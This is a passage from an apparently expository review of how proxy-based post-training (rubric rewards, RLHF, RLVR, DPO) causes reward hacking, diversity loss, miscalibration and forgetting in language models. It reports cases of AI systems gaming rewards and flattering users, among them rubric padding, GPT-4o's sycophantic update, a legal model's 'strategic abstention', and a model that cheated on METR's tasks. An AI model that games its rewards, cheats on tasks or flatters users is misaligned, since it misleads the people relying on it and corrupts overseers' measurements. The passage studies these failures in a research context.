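Many developers now replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have another language model check which criteria an answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and tested on a different set. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72% while the gold score fell, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

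Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of such a gap. The model that checks the answers may make mistakes, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong checker and had three frontier models judge the results. In the medical run with the weak checker, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end of training.

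A strong checker did not solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the starting model in 85.8% of comparisons, but judges who rated the answers as a whole, without the rubric, preferred the starting model in 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, so a longer answer could satisfy more of them, and few penalised false or irrelevant additions.

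This resembles the theorem about omitted attributes, in that coverage rose while accuracy and brevity fell. But a model that includes too many claims may still be able to tell true claims from false ones as well as before. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational, and they did not test whether the trained model could still write a short, accurate answer when asked.

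### Diversity

Most rewards score one answer at a time, so they do not measure whether a model's answers differ from each other. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared the stages of training with human feedback. Reinforcement learning made the models generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but it made their answers less diverse, both when they answered one prompt repeatedly and when they answered different prompts.

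In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models, using the versions with about 7 billion parameters. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much these differed in meaning. The Think models learned from reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mixture. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

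| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, caused most of the loss of diversity. A model that closely imitates two teachers will give answers as uniform as theirs. Reinforcement learning on its own left diversity nearly intact. Its effect depended on the earlier training and the task. The same stage slightly raised diversity in the Think models, but in the Instruct models it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems.

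On creative writing, the Think model's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. The 16 stories it wrote for a prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9 in the base model. On nearly all tasks, switching off the model's written reasoning did not restore diversity, and accuracy fell on harder tasks.

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because wrong answers also add to diversity. If a base model gives four different answers to a sum and a trained model always gives the right one, the trained model's answers are less diverse but more accurate. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers alone. 83% of the decline remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Judges also preferred the trained Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97%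 of the time. Whether the narrowing is a Goodhart failure depends on whether the designer wants one good story or many different ones.

### Does maximising reward narrow a model by itself?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the narrowing follows from the objective of maximising average reward, even with perfect exploration. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes, with a score for each that a softmax function converts into probabilities. If *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the average reward, ordinary gradient training changes its score at the rate *pa*. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*,

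d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Both correct answers beat the average by the same amount, but the likelier one gets a larger push because its probability multiplies the update. Solving the equations gives these shares:

| Stage | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
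| Start | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answer down to 1% | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong answer down to 0.01% | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

The second correct answer almost disappears even though the reward never penalised it. Sinha and colleagues observed something similar on a grid with four equally good regions. They trained a model with GRPO, a common method that compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for its group. The model put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model found all four regions, which supports their explanation of the cause.

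The paper overstates how inevitable the collapse is. It says the collapse does not depend on unequal rewards, but if every possible outcome has the same reward, every *a* is zero and the paper's equation predicts no change. In the example, the drift also slows as the wrong answer disappears. A KL penalty changes the objective too. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each starting probability by *e*^(reward/*λ*), where *λ* is the penalty's strength, so two equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio of 3 to 2.

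However, learned reward models rarely give two answers the same score, and the same formula greatly magnifies small differences. With *λ* at 0.02, scoring 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by about 148. Maximising reward can therefore make a model's answers much less diverse, but the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, so this doesn't always happen quickly.

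A model's reasoning can vary from one attempt to the next yet hardly depend on the problem. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of narrowing in language models that act over several steps, such as planning a route or browsing a website. The paper detects it by testing whether a piece of reasoning is more probable given its own prompt than given the other prompts in the batch. With 64 prompts, random guessing would identify the right one 1.6% of the time. In the experiments, a measure of this dependence on the prompt had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of randomness had slightly negative correlations.

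The researchers attribute the change to weak feedback. If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the reward gives no reason to prefer one attempt over another. The update is then controlled by two penalties, one for straying from the starting model and one for low randomness. Neither depends on what the problem requires. Training only on the problems where rewards varied most made the reasoning depend more on the prompt and improved performance. The decline came from a reward that often gave no guidance, not from a clear reward that measured the wrong thing.

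### Breadth of reasoning

RLVR rewards a model for each attempt that solves a problem. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, but pass@*k*, the share solved at least once in *k* attempts, can also capture problems that the model solves only occasionally. If a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training leaves it solving six of them 90% of the time and the other four never, pass@1 rises to 54% while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 60%.

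*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when both had one attempt at a problem, but worse when both had many. On this reading, the training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but left them unable to solve some others that the base models could.

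*ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite after much longer reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The trained model outperformed its base model across many values of *k* and solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. Both results can be right because they concern different amounts and kinds of training. Together they are evidence against the view that RLVR must narrow what a model can solve.

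*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared which problems models could solve, as well as how many. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning enabled models to solve some new problems but made them unable to solve others they could solve before. The model trained by reinforcement learning left more problems unsolved than the fine-tuned one. Pass@*k* can therefore stay steady when a model loses the ability to solve some problems, if it gains the ability to solve others.

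Fine-tuning can also narrow reasoning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares moderately and heavily fine-tuned models before any reinforcement learning. Heavy fine-tuning cut the training loss, the proxy in this case, from 0.111 to 0.002 and raised pass@1 on a set of mathematics problems slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%. But pass@*k*, the chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts, fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

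A high pass@*k* may be partly due to luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A base model that guesses widely benefits more from this than a trained model that repeats one answer. Pass@*k* can also understate a model's ability, since a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts will look unsolvable in 88% of tests with 128 attempts. To show that a model has lost or gained the ability to solve a problem, researchers need to check its working as well as its answer, and to sample enough attempts.

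The dispute also matters less on easier problems. Karouzos and colleagues found that all their Olmo models, including the base, solved 94% to 97% of a set of school mathematics problems within 16 attempts. With one attempt, the base model solved 56% and the Think model 93%. At least on this test, training made the model much more reliable with no visible loss of breadth.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training made it considerably less so. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training with human feedback, describes this as a more general risk.

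Training a model to predict text rewards calibration. If the model can't tell two kinds of situation apart, and one answer is right in 70% of cases and another in the other 30%, its prediction loss is lowest when it gives the first answer a probability of 70%. A reward for correct answers instead favours a model that behaves as if it were certain, because always giving the first answer earns an average of 0.7, while giving it 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

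A KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 99.2% of the time. In this simple case, the model still gives higher probabilities to better-supported answers, and anyone who knew the reward and the penalty could calculate the 70% from the 99.2%. Poor calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost information about how likely its answers are to be correct.

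In *When RL Fails after SFT*, heavy fine-tuning cut the average randomness of the model's next-token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024, leaving almost all the probability on a single token. The model solved fewer than one problem in six at the first attempt, so its certainty about each token was a poor guide to whether its solution was right. This does not establish that the model was miscalibrated, because a model can be nearly certain how to continue a sentence without being certain of its conclusion. Establishing that would require comparing its confidence in whole answers with their accuracy.

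### Judgement under user approval

People's approval is also a proxy, and it failed publicly in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, reviews the case in a lecture (Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*).

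In an account published that May, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, this reward outweighed the main ones. The update did well on the usual tests, and users who tried it in a comparison preferred it. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but no test before release measured sycophancy.

This case is harder to dismiss than a synthetic experiment because both the ratings and the preference in the comparison came from real people. A user may like being agreed with and still be worse off for it, especially if the agreement confirms a delusion. The gold reward model could not capture this gap between approval and intent.

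The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew is limited evidence that a model lost judgement. A model can praise a bad plan because it no longer recognises the flaw or because praise earned more reward in training, and the published transcripts look the same either way. Withdrawing the update does not distinguish these explanations, since it replaced the whole model. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve, and agreeing with users is presumably easier to learn than giving better advice.

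### Training that spares other abilities

Two methods can train a model similarly well on the same narrow task but cause different amounts of forgetting, so a proxy's narrowness doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities considerably better at a similar level of success on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved, measured by the KL divergence from the base model on the new task.

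Reinforcement learning can move a model less than fine-tuning on example answers does, because it learns from the model's own attempts, whereas example answers can come from anywhere. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a familiar method 9% of the time, by an unfamiliar method 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning that only removes the failures would leave the two methods at 90% and 10%, with a KL divergence from the base model of 2.3. Fine-tuning on solutions that all use the unfamiliar method would push that method to 100%, with a divergence of 4.6. Both models would then always solve the problem, but the second would have moved twice as far from the base model.

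*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to generalise well. In a shallow model, reinforcement learning produced a balanced spread of answers, while fine-tuning generalised only to methods that were common enough in its examples. Sinha and colleagues predict a collapse onto one answer, but they describe what happens when training goes on indefinitely, whereas the shallow model needs only a single update.

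Proxy training can improve abilities outside its main purpose. Lambert notes that the preference-optimisation stage of Tülu 3, an open set of models and training methods, made the models' answers chattier but also improved their mathematics and programming. In an early report on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, however, direct preference optimisation raised human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Because the same type of training can help or harm the same skills, it is hard to predict from the method alone what a model will lose. The data and the length of training probably matter more.

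Reinforcement learning can still harm unmeasured abilities. *RL's Razor* compares it with fine-tuning on the same task, not with leaving the model alone. Staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee that abilities are preserved either. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

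### Lost ability or gamed measurement

By the end of that training, the legal model's accuracy on 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more authoritative despite being less accurate. The paper's title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention". The drop does not establish that the model forgot any law, because a model that avoids committing to a verdict will score badly even if it could still work out the right one.

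A drop in score can also suggest a decline that did not happen. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version called Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. According to Lambert, Meta had entered an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the model it released, which was a different one, later ranked far lower.

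METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated on some of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

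The two figures differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same attempts by the same model. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. A developer who used one scoring rule before training and the other after it could report a large gain or loss even if nothing else had changed.

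## What proxy training does inside language models

Researchers cannot tell from worse answers alone whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it, so they have also measured how post-training changes models' activations and weights. If the collapse claim holds for language models, representations should lose dimensions in the training stages that damage abilities, but the measurements only partly fit that pattern.

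### Rank under three kinds of post-training

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank during the training of Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise under DPO to its similarity to contrastive learning. DPO's loss has the same form as a contrastive loss that pairs each preferred answer with one rejected answer. Training a network to tell examples apart tends to spread its representations over more dimensions.

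The fall under RLVR coincided with a narrower range of solutions. On AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR solved more problems than its starting model when given 16 attempts at each (pass@16), but fewer when given 256 (pass@256). Copies saved partway through RLVR also beat the final model at pass@256. The collapse claim predicts this narrowing, although longer and more varied RLVR has widened the range of problems other models can solve.

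A model can also narrow its search without losing a dimension. Suppose it tries one method on a problem 73% of the time and another 27% of the time. If we multiply by five the weights that turn its last activations into scores, these figures become 99.3% and 0.7%. The model will now rarely find solutions that need the second method, but its activations, and therefore their effective rank, are the same.

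Certainty and rank seem to change separately. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that in the closely related Tülu 3 models, the probabilities for an answer's first token became more concentrated at every training stage. In Tülu 3.1, rank rose during the first two stages. Something other than the fall in rank during RLVR may therefore have narrowed the model's search.

A high rank does not ensure that a model does well on unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues took copies of OLMo-2-1B, a smaller open model, from successive points in its initial training on text. They fine-tuned each copy on one set of conversations, then tested it on held-out examples from that set and on a different set. Copies with more initial training had a higher rank and did better on the held-out examples. On the different set, their loss increased according to the paper's text, but their performance levelled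 off according to a caption.

In a related test, a language model compared answers from copies fine-tuned on the first set with answers from copies fine-tuned on the second. The first group's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as initial training went on and rank rose. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raises rank while making models less robust. But this experiment varied the amount of initial training, and the evidence that rank rises during fine-tuning comes from a different model.

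As with the science questions in SciQ, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved while rank was falling. In Pythia models, most of the improvement came late in initial training. The models' tendency to reproduce common short phrases from their training text had peaked earlier, towards the end of a phase of rising rank. As rank then fell, the models shifted from short phrases to longer contexts.

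Li and colleagues reproduced the late fall in rank in a small linear model. It occurred only if some tokens were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. It disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. The model was trained to predict all the tokens, so rank can fall even when the metric doesn't ignore most of what the designer wants.

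### Rank across a chain of fine-tuning stages

Liu and colleagues report that effective rank falls under supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of the trend in Tülu 3.1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on general instructions, then mathematics, programming and the refusal of unsafe requests. After each stage, they measured effective rank as a fraction of the available dimensions. The future-task score is how well a copy of the model from each stage performs on a new task after a short, fixed amount of training on it.

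| Last stage completed | Effective rank | Target score | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Programming | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Refusals | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

If these figures are reliable, the model improved at what it was learning while becoming worse at learning anything else. But they are weak evidence, because the table has no error bars and the text describes the target score as rising monotonically although it dips from 67.5 to 66.9. The target score also measures whatever the model has just learned, which changes from mathematics to programming to refusing requests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

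Across the five rows, rank has a correlation of 0.993 with the future-task score, but the number of completed stages correlates with that score almost as strongly (−0.985). Any side effect that builds up steadily with training would look like a cause. A further short round of general instruction training raised the rank to 0.64 and the future-task score to 65.2, which is harder to explain by the number of stages. That round could still have helped with the new task for reasons unrelated to rank.

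Liu and colleagues suggest why low variance might slow later learning. In their simplified model, the number of examples needed to learn a new task is proportional to 1/*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of activations along the direction the task depends on. Cutting that variance to a quarter would therefore quadruple the number of examples needed.

Their model also allows rank to fall without any direction shrinking, because successive stages may keep adding variance to the same few directions. Suppose 100 directions each have a variance of 1, and training raises one of them to 20. The participation ratio falls from 100 to about 28 and the effective rank from 100 to about 72, but the other 99 directions keep their variance. By the 1/*σ*² rule, a task that depends on one of those 99 needs no more examples than before, although a few dominant directions can slow learning in other ways. The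 table does not show which of these changes happened in Qwen.

### Crowding in the weights

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, blame some of DPO's failures on "neuron collapse". In neuron collapse, the incoming weight vectors of many neurons point in similar directions, so the neurons respond to similar things and become partly redundant. This differs from neural collapse in image classifiers, which concerns a network's activations rather than its weights.

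Yang and colleagues measure this crowding by *hyperspherical energy*. They scale each neuron's vector to length 1, giving *ŵ*ᵢ, and compute

Σ 1/‖*ŵ*ᵢ − *ŵ*ⱼ‖,

summed over all pairs of different neurons. Two neurons at right angles contribute about 0.7, and two neurons 10° apart contribute about 5.7. In the first two layers of the models they examined, DPO increased the energy and supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The increase was larger when the KL penalty was weaker.

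Yang and colleagues trace the crowding to DPO's objective, which rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The probability of a preferred answer cannot exceed 1, so the model can often widen the gap more easily by making the rejected answer less likely. They confirmed on held-out examples that DPO mainly did this. They argue that suppressing everything associated with rejected answers leads to long, repetitive text and forgotten knowledge.

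In a test for forgetting, Llama-3-8B learned eight sets of commonsense questions and was then trained to follow instructions. RoPO, the paper's own method, rotates each layer's neurons together during preference training so that the angles between them stay the same. LoRA trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and does not hold the angles constant. SimPO and IPO are variants of preference optimisation with different losses. The first row gives the results before instruction training.

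| Training | Instruction-following win rate | Average on commonsense questions | BoolQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions only | 3.4% | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% | 73.0% |
| SimPO | 12.7% | 70.5% | 33.6% |
| IPO | 7.6% | 85.1% | 74.9% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% | 74.4% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% | 74.7% |

Ordinary DPO caused little forgetting here, with a drop of 1.2 points. SimPO caused a much larger drop, but part of it may not be forgetting. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that knew nothing should get about half right by guessing. The SimPO model's score of 33.6% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

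RoPO retained the earlier abilities and followed instructions best, as expected if crowding causes the damage. However, DPO with LoRA also prevented the forgetting on average, without holding the angles fixed. RoPO trains only 0.015% of the parameters, so it may preserve old abilities partly by changing less. Fixing the angles may have helped more with instruction-following, because a similar method that let the angles change did worse on those tests.

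Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that post-training hardly changes the singular values of the weight matrices. A weight matrix maps certain input directions to output directions, and its singular values measure the strength of each connection. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 sequences of post-training stages in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Compared as lists, the singular values before and after every stage had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. The changes in singular values did not clearly distinguish fine-tuning from reinforcement learning.

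A matrix can lose many dimensions even when the similarity is that high. If it had 100 singular values of 10 and another 100 of 0.1, erasing all the small ones would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.99995. A high similarity is therefore good evidence against a large change in the directions with the largest singular values, but weak evidence about those with the smallest. The small directions may well matter, since removing a language model's largest ones hardly affected its answers to science questions.

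Qi and colleagues also tested which parts of the weight changes improved performance. They divided each change into three parts: one strengthens or weakens existing connections, one connects existing inputs to different outputs, and one lets a layer read or write directions that its original weights did not use. They then removed the first part and kept the other two. Training had raised the average score on five mathematics tests by at least a point in 25 stages, and in 24 of these the altered model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

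The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Removing the changes in strength lowered its score by 20.3 points. It also reconsidered its reasoning more often, writing "Wait" about 172 times per answer instead of 46, and often failed to reach a conclusion.

For most of these models, then, improving at mathematics did not depend on weakening old connections. The tests did not address whether abilities outside mathematics got worse. Crowding could also occur without much effect on the singular values, because a few pairs of nearly identical neurons can greatly raise the hyperspherical energy. Widespread crowding, though, should have made the singular values visibly more uneven.

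### New mechanisms or new uses

Training can change behaviour without changing the number of dimensions. The model might use different directions for the same behaviour, or use the old directions more or less often. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities for two faults, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition.

Researchers first looked for the neurons whose activity best predicted each fault in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Between 20 and 61 neurons were enough to predict repetition, and between 42 and 101 were enough for sycophancy. Within each group of neurons, the researchers found the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in activity. Amplifying the repetition directions made the models repeat themselves more, so these directions were not just correlated with the fault.

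The researchers compared training methods only on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies to show more or less of each fault, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. They then measured the overlap between the old and new directions, which is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. An overlap of 1 means the directions span the same space, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

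The average overlap was 0.745 after fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO. Running DPO after fine-tuning did not move the directions back. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while optimising a reward mostly changes how the model uses geometry it already has. Results from 23 models support their description of the two faults, but their conclusion about training is based on one model, and they tested DPO but no reinforcement learning.

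DPO may also have moved the directions less because it changed the behaviour less. Wang and colleagues give two behaviour scores for each copy. After DPO, the copies trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and 0.474, and those trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.342 and 0.436. After fine-tuning, the copies trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.886 and 0.646, and the others scored 0.442 and 0.330. A fairer comparison would use copies whose behaviour had changed by the same amount.

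Even fine-tuning, which moved much of the behaviour elsewhere, did not erase the old directions. Wang and colleagues found that in the fine-tuned copies, the original model's directions still separated examples with and without the fault 81% to 97% as well as the new directions did.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) finds a similar contrast for reinforcement learning. It uses crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models with one shared list of features and estimate how strongly each model uses each feature. Fine-tuning on worked solutions created many features found almost only in the new model and left others almost only in the old one. Reinforcement learning on final answers produced far fewer features of either kind. A feature that seems to have vanished may still exist in a form the crosscoder does not match, so the number of features found almost only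 in the old model is not an exact count of lost directions.

Rewarding only the final answer disturbed the model's features less than training on worked solutions did, even though the reward contains far less detail. This is evidence against the simple claim that a narrower training signal makes a model lose more representational dimensions. It also fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

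### Reward hacking and the path of the weights

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single direction dominates the change reinforcement learning makes to each weight matrix. Applying only that part of the change reproduced much of the trained model's way of reasoning. But a low-rank change does not imply a low-rank model, because adding a rank-one matrix to a full-rank matrix can lower its rank by at most one.

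Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggest that reward hacking appears when training leaves this compact path. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. They compared the main direction of the weight change at step 20 with that at step 80, both in this run and in one without hacking.

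In the clean run, the average similarity between the two directions was around 0.8. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1. This does not establish that drifting caused the hacking, because a model that starts to learn a shortcut after learning mathematics would presumably change its weights in a new direction whatever the cause.

Their remedy begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. They record the main directions in which this training changes each layer's output, and during reinforcement learning they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

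| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Updates restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Updates restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

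Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the true reward later fell to zero. With updates restricted to one direction, the proxy reward had not reached that level after 400 steps. With five or ten directions, hacking began only after about 200 steps.

Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model. The restricted runs also had the benefit of clean data, and the restriction discards most of each update. Repeating the experiment with the same number of random directions would help separate the value of the clean directions from the effect of changing the model less.

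The result does not support dimension loss as the cause of the hacking. These directions describe changes to the weights, and Deng and colleagues did not test whether the activations had lost the information needed for mathematics. A model that relies on a loophole may score zero when the loophole is removed and still be able to solve the problems. Restricting training to fewer directions also protected the goal, whereas, according to the collapse claim, the danger is that the model has too few.

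### Layers, texts and training methods

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Li et al., Liu et al. and Wang et al. studied activations, Yang et al. and Qi et al. studied weights, and Deng et al. studied changes in weights. DPO could both bring some neurons' weights closer together in early layers, as Yang et al. found, and spread activations over more dimensions in later layers, as Li et al. found.

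Whether a difference appears can depend on which layer is measured. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured the effective rank of the weight changes in each layer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave fairly similar ranks in the early layers, but fine-tuning gave lower ranks than reinforcement learning in deeper layers. Even studies of the same method may find an effect in different layers. For RoPO, Yang and colleagues show crowding in the first two layers, while the earlier *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports it in some middle and high layers.

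The findings on fine-tuning may conflict partly because they come from different kinds of text. For initial training, Li and colleagues measured the activation at the last token of passages from the web, and they probably did the same for post-training. Liu and colleagues used 12,000 prompts with answers and sampled tokens throughout. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write all its answers in one style, the activations within those answers may become more alike. Web passages contain few such answers, so their activations could spread out at the same time.

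The training also differed. Tülu's developers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on one broad mixture of about 940,000 examples, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model in separate stages, by default with LoRA. Training on a broad mixture rewards keeping many distinctions at once, but a stage devoted to refusals does little to preserve those that matter only for programming. Rank fell by 0.05 in the refusal stage and in the mathematics stage, and by 0.03 in each of the other two.

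These differences do not resolve every contradiction. Liu and colleagues report that rank had already fallen from 0.74 to 0.71 after the general-instruction stage, the stage most similar to Tülu's fine-tuning, yet rank rose during Tülu's fine-tuning. They also report that preference optimisation makes activations point in more similar directions, while Li and colleagues find that DPO spreads them out. A shift in the average activation could produce both results, but only if the similarity increased mainly in the uncentred activations.

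Rank fell in Tülu 3.1 during RLVR, but in the crosscoder study, reinforcement learning left most features in place. Both results could be true if RLVR reduced the variance of many features without removing them, or increased the variance of a few. In either case, a probe might still recover information the model represented before RLVR, and the lower rank would not explain why the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts.

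## Whether lost abilities can be recovered or preserved

If a probe can read a feature from a model's activations, the model still contains the feature but may be unable to use it. Recovery experiments address this by retraining a small part of a network, or all of it briefly, and measuring how much of a missing ability returns.

### Retraining only the last layer

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs for testing whether a network can distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by detecting water. It then tends to fail on the exceptions, such as a landbird in front of a lake. The rarest of the four combinations of bird and background appears in 56 of the 4,795 training images.

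In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated whether these networks had failed to learn about birds or were giving the background too much weight. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset and measured accuracy on the group where each network did worst. They then repeated the test with the birds on a plain grey background.

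| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background always matched the type of bird in training, the network did worse than guessing on its worst group. But it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

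Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer of ordinarily trained networks and trained the new layer on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. They left the other layers unchanged. They did the same for classifiers of hair colour (CelebA), the logical relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) and toxic comments (CivilComments).

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
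|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A new last layer can only reweight features the rest of the network already computes, so the features needed for the worst groups must have existed before the retraining. The averages fell because they weight each group by how common it is in the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that retraining made every network worse.

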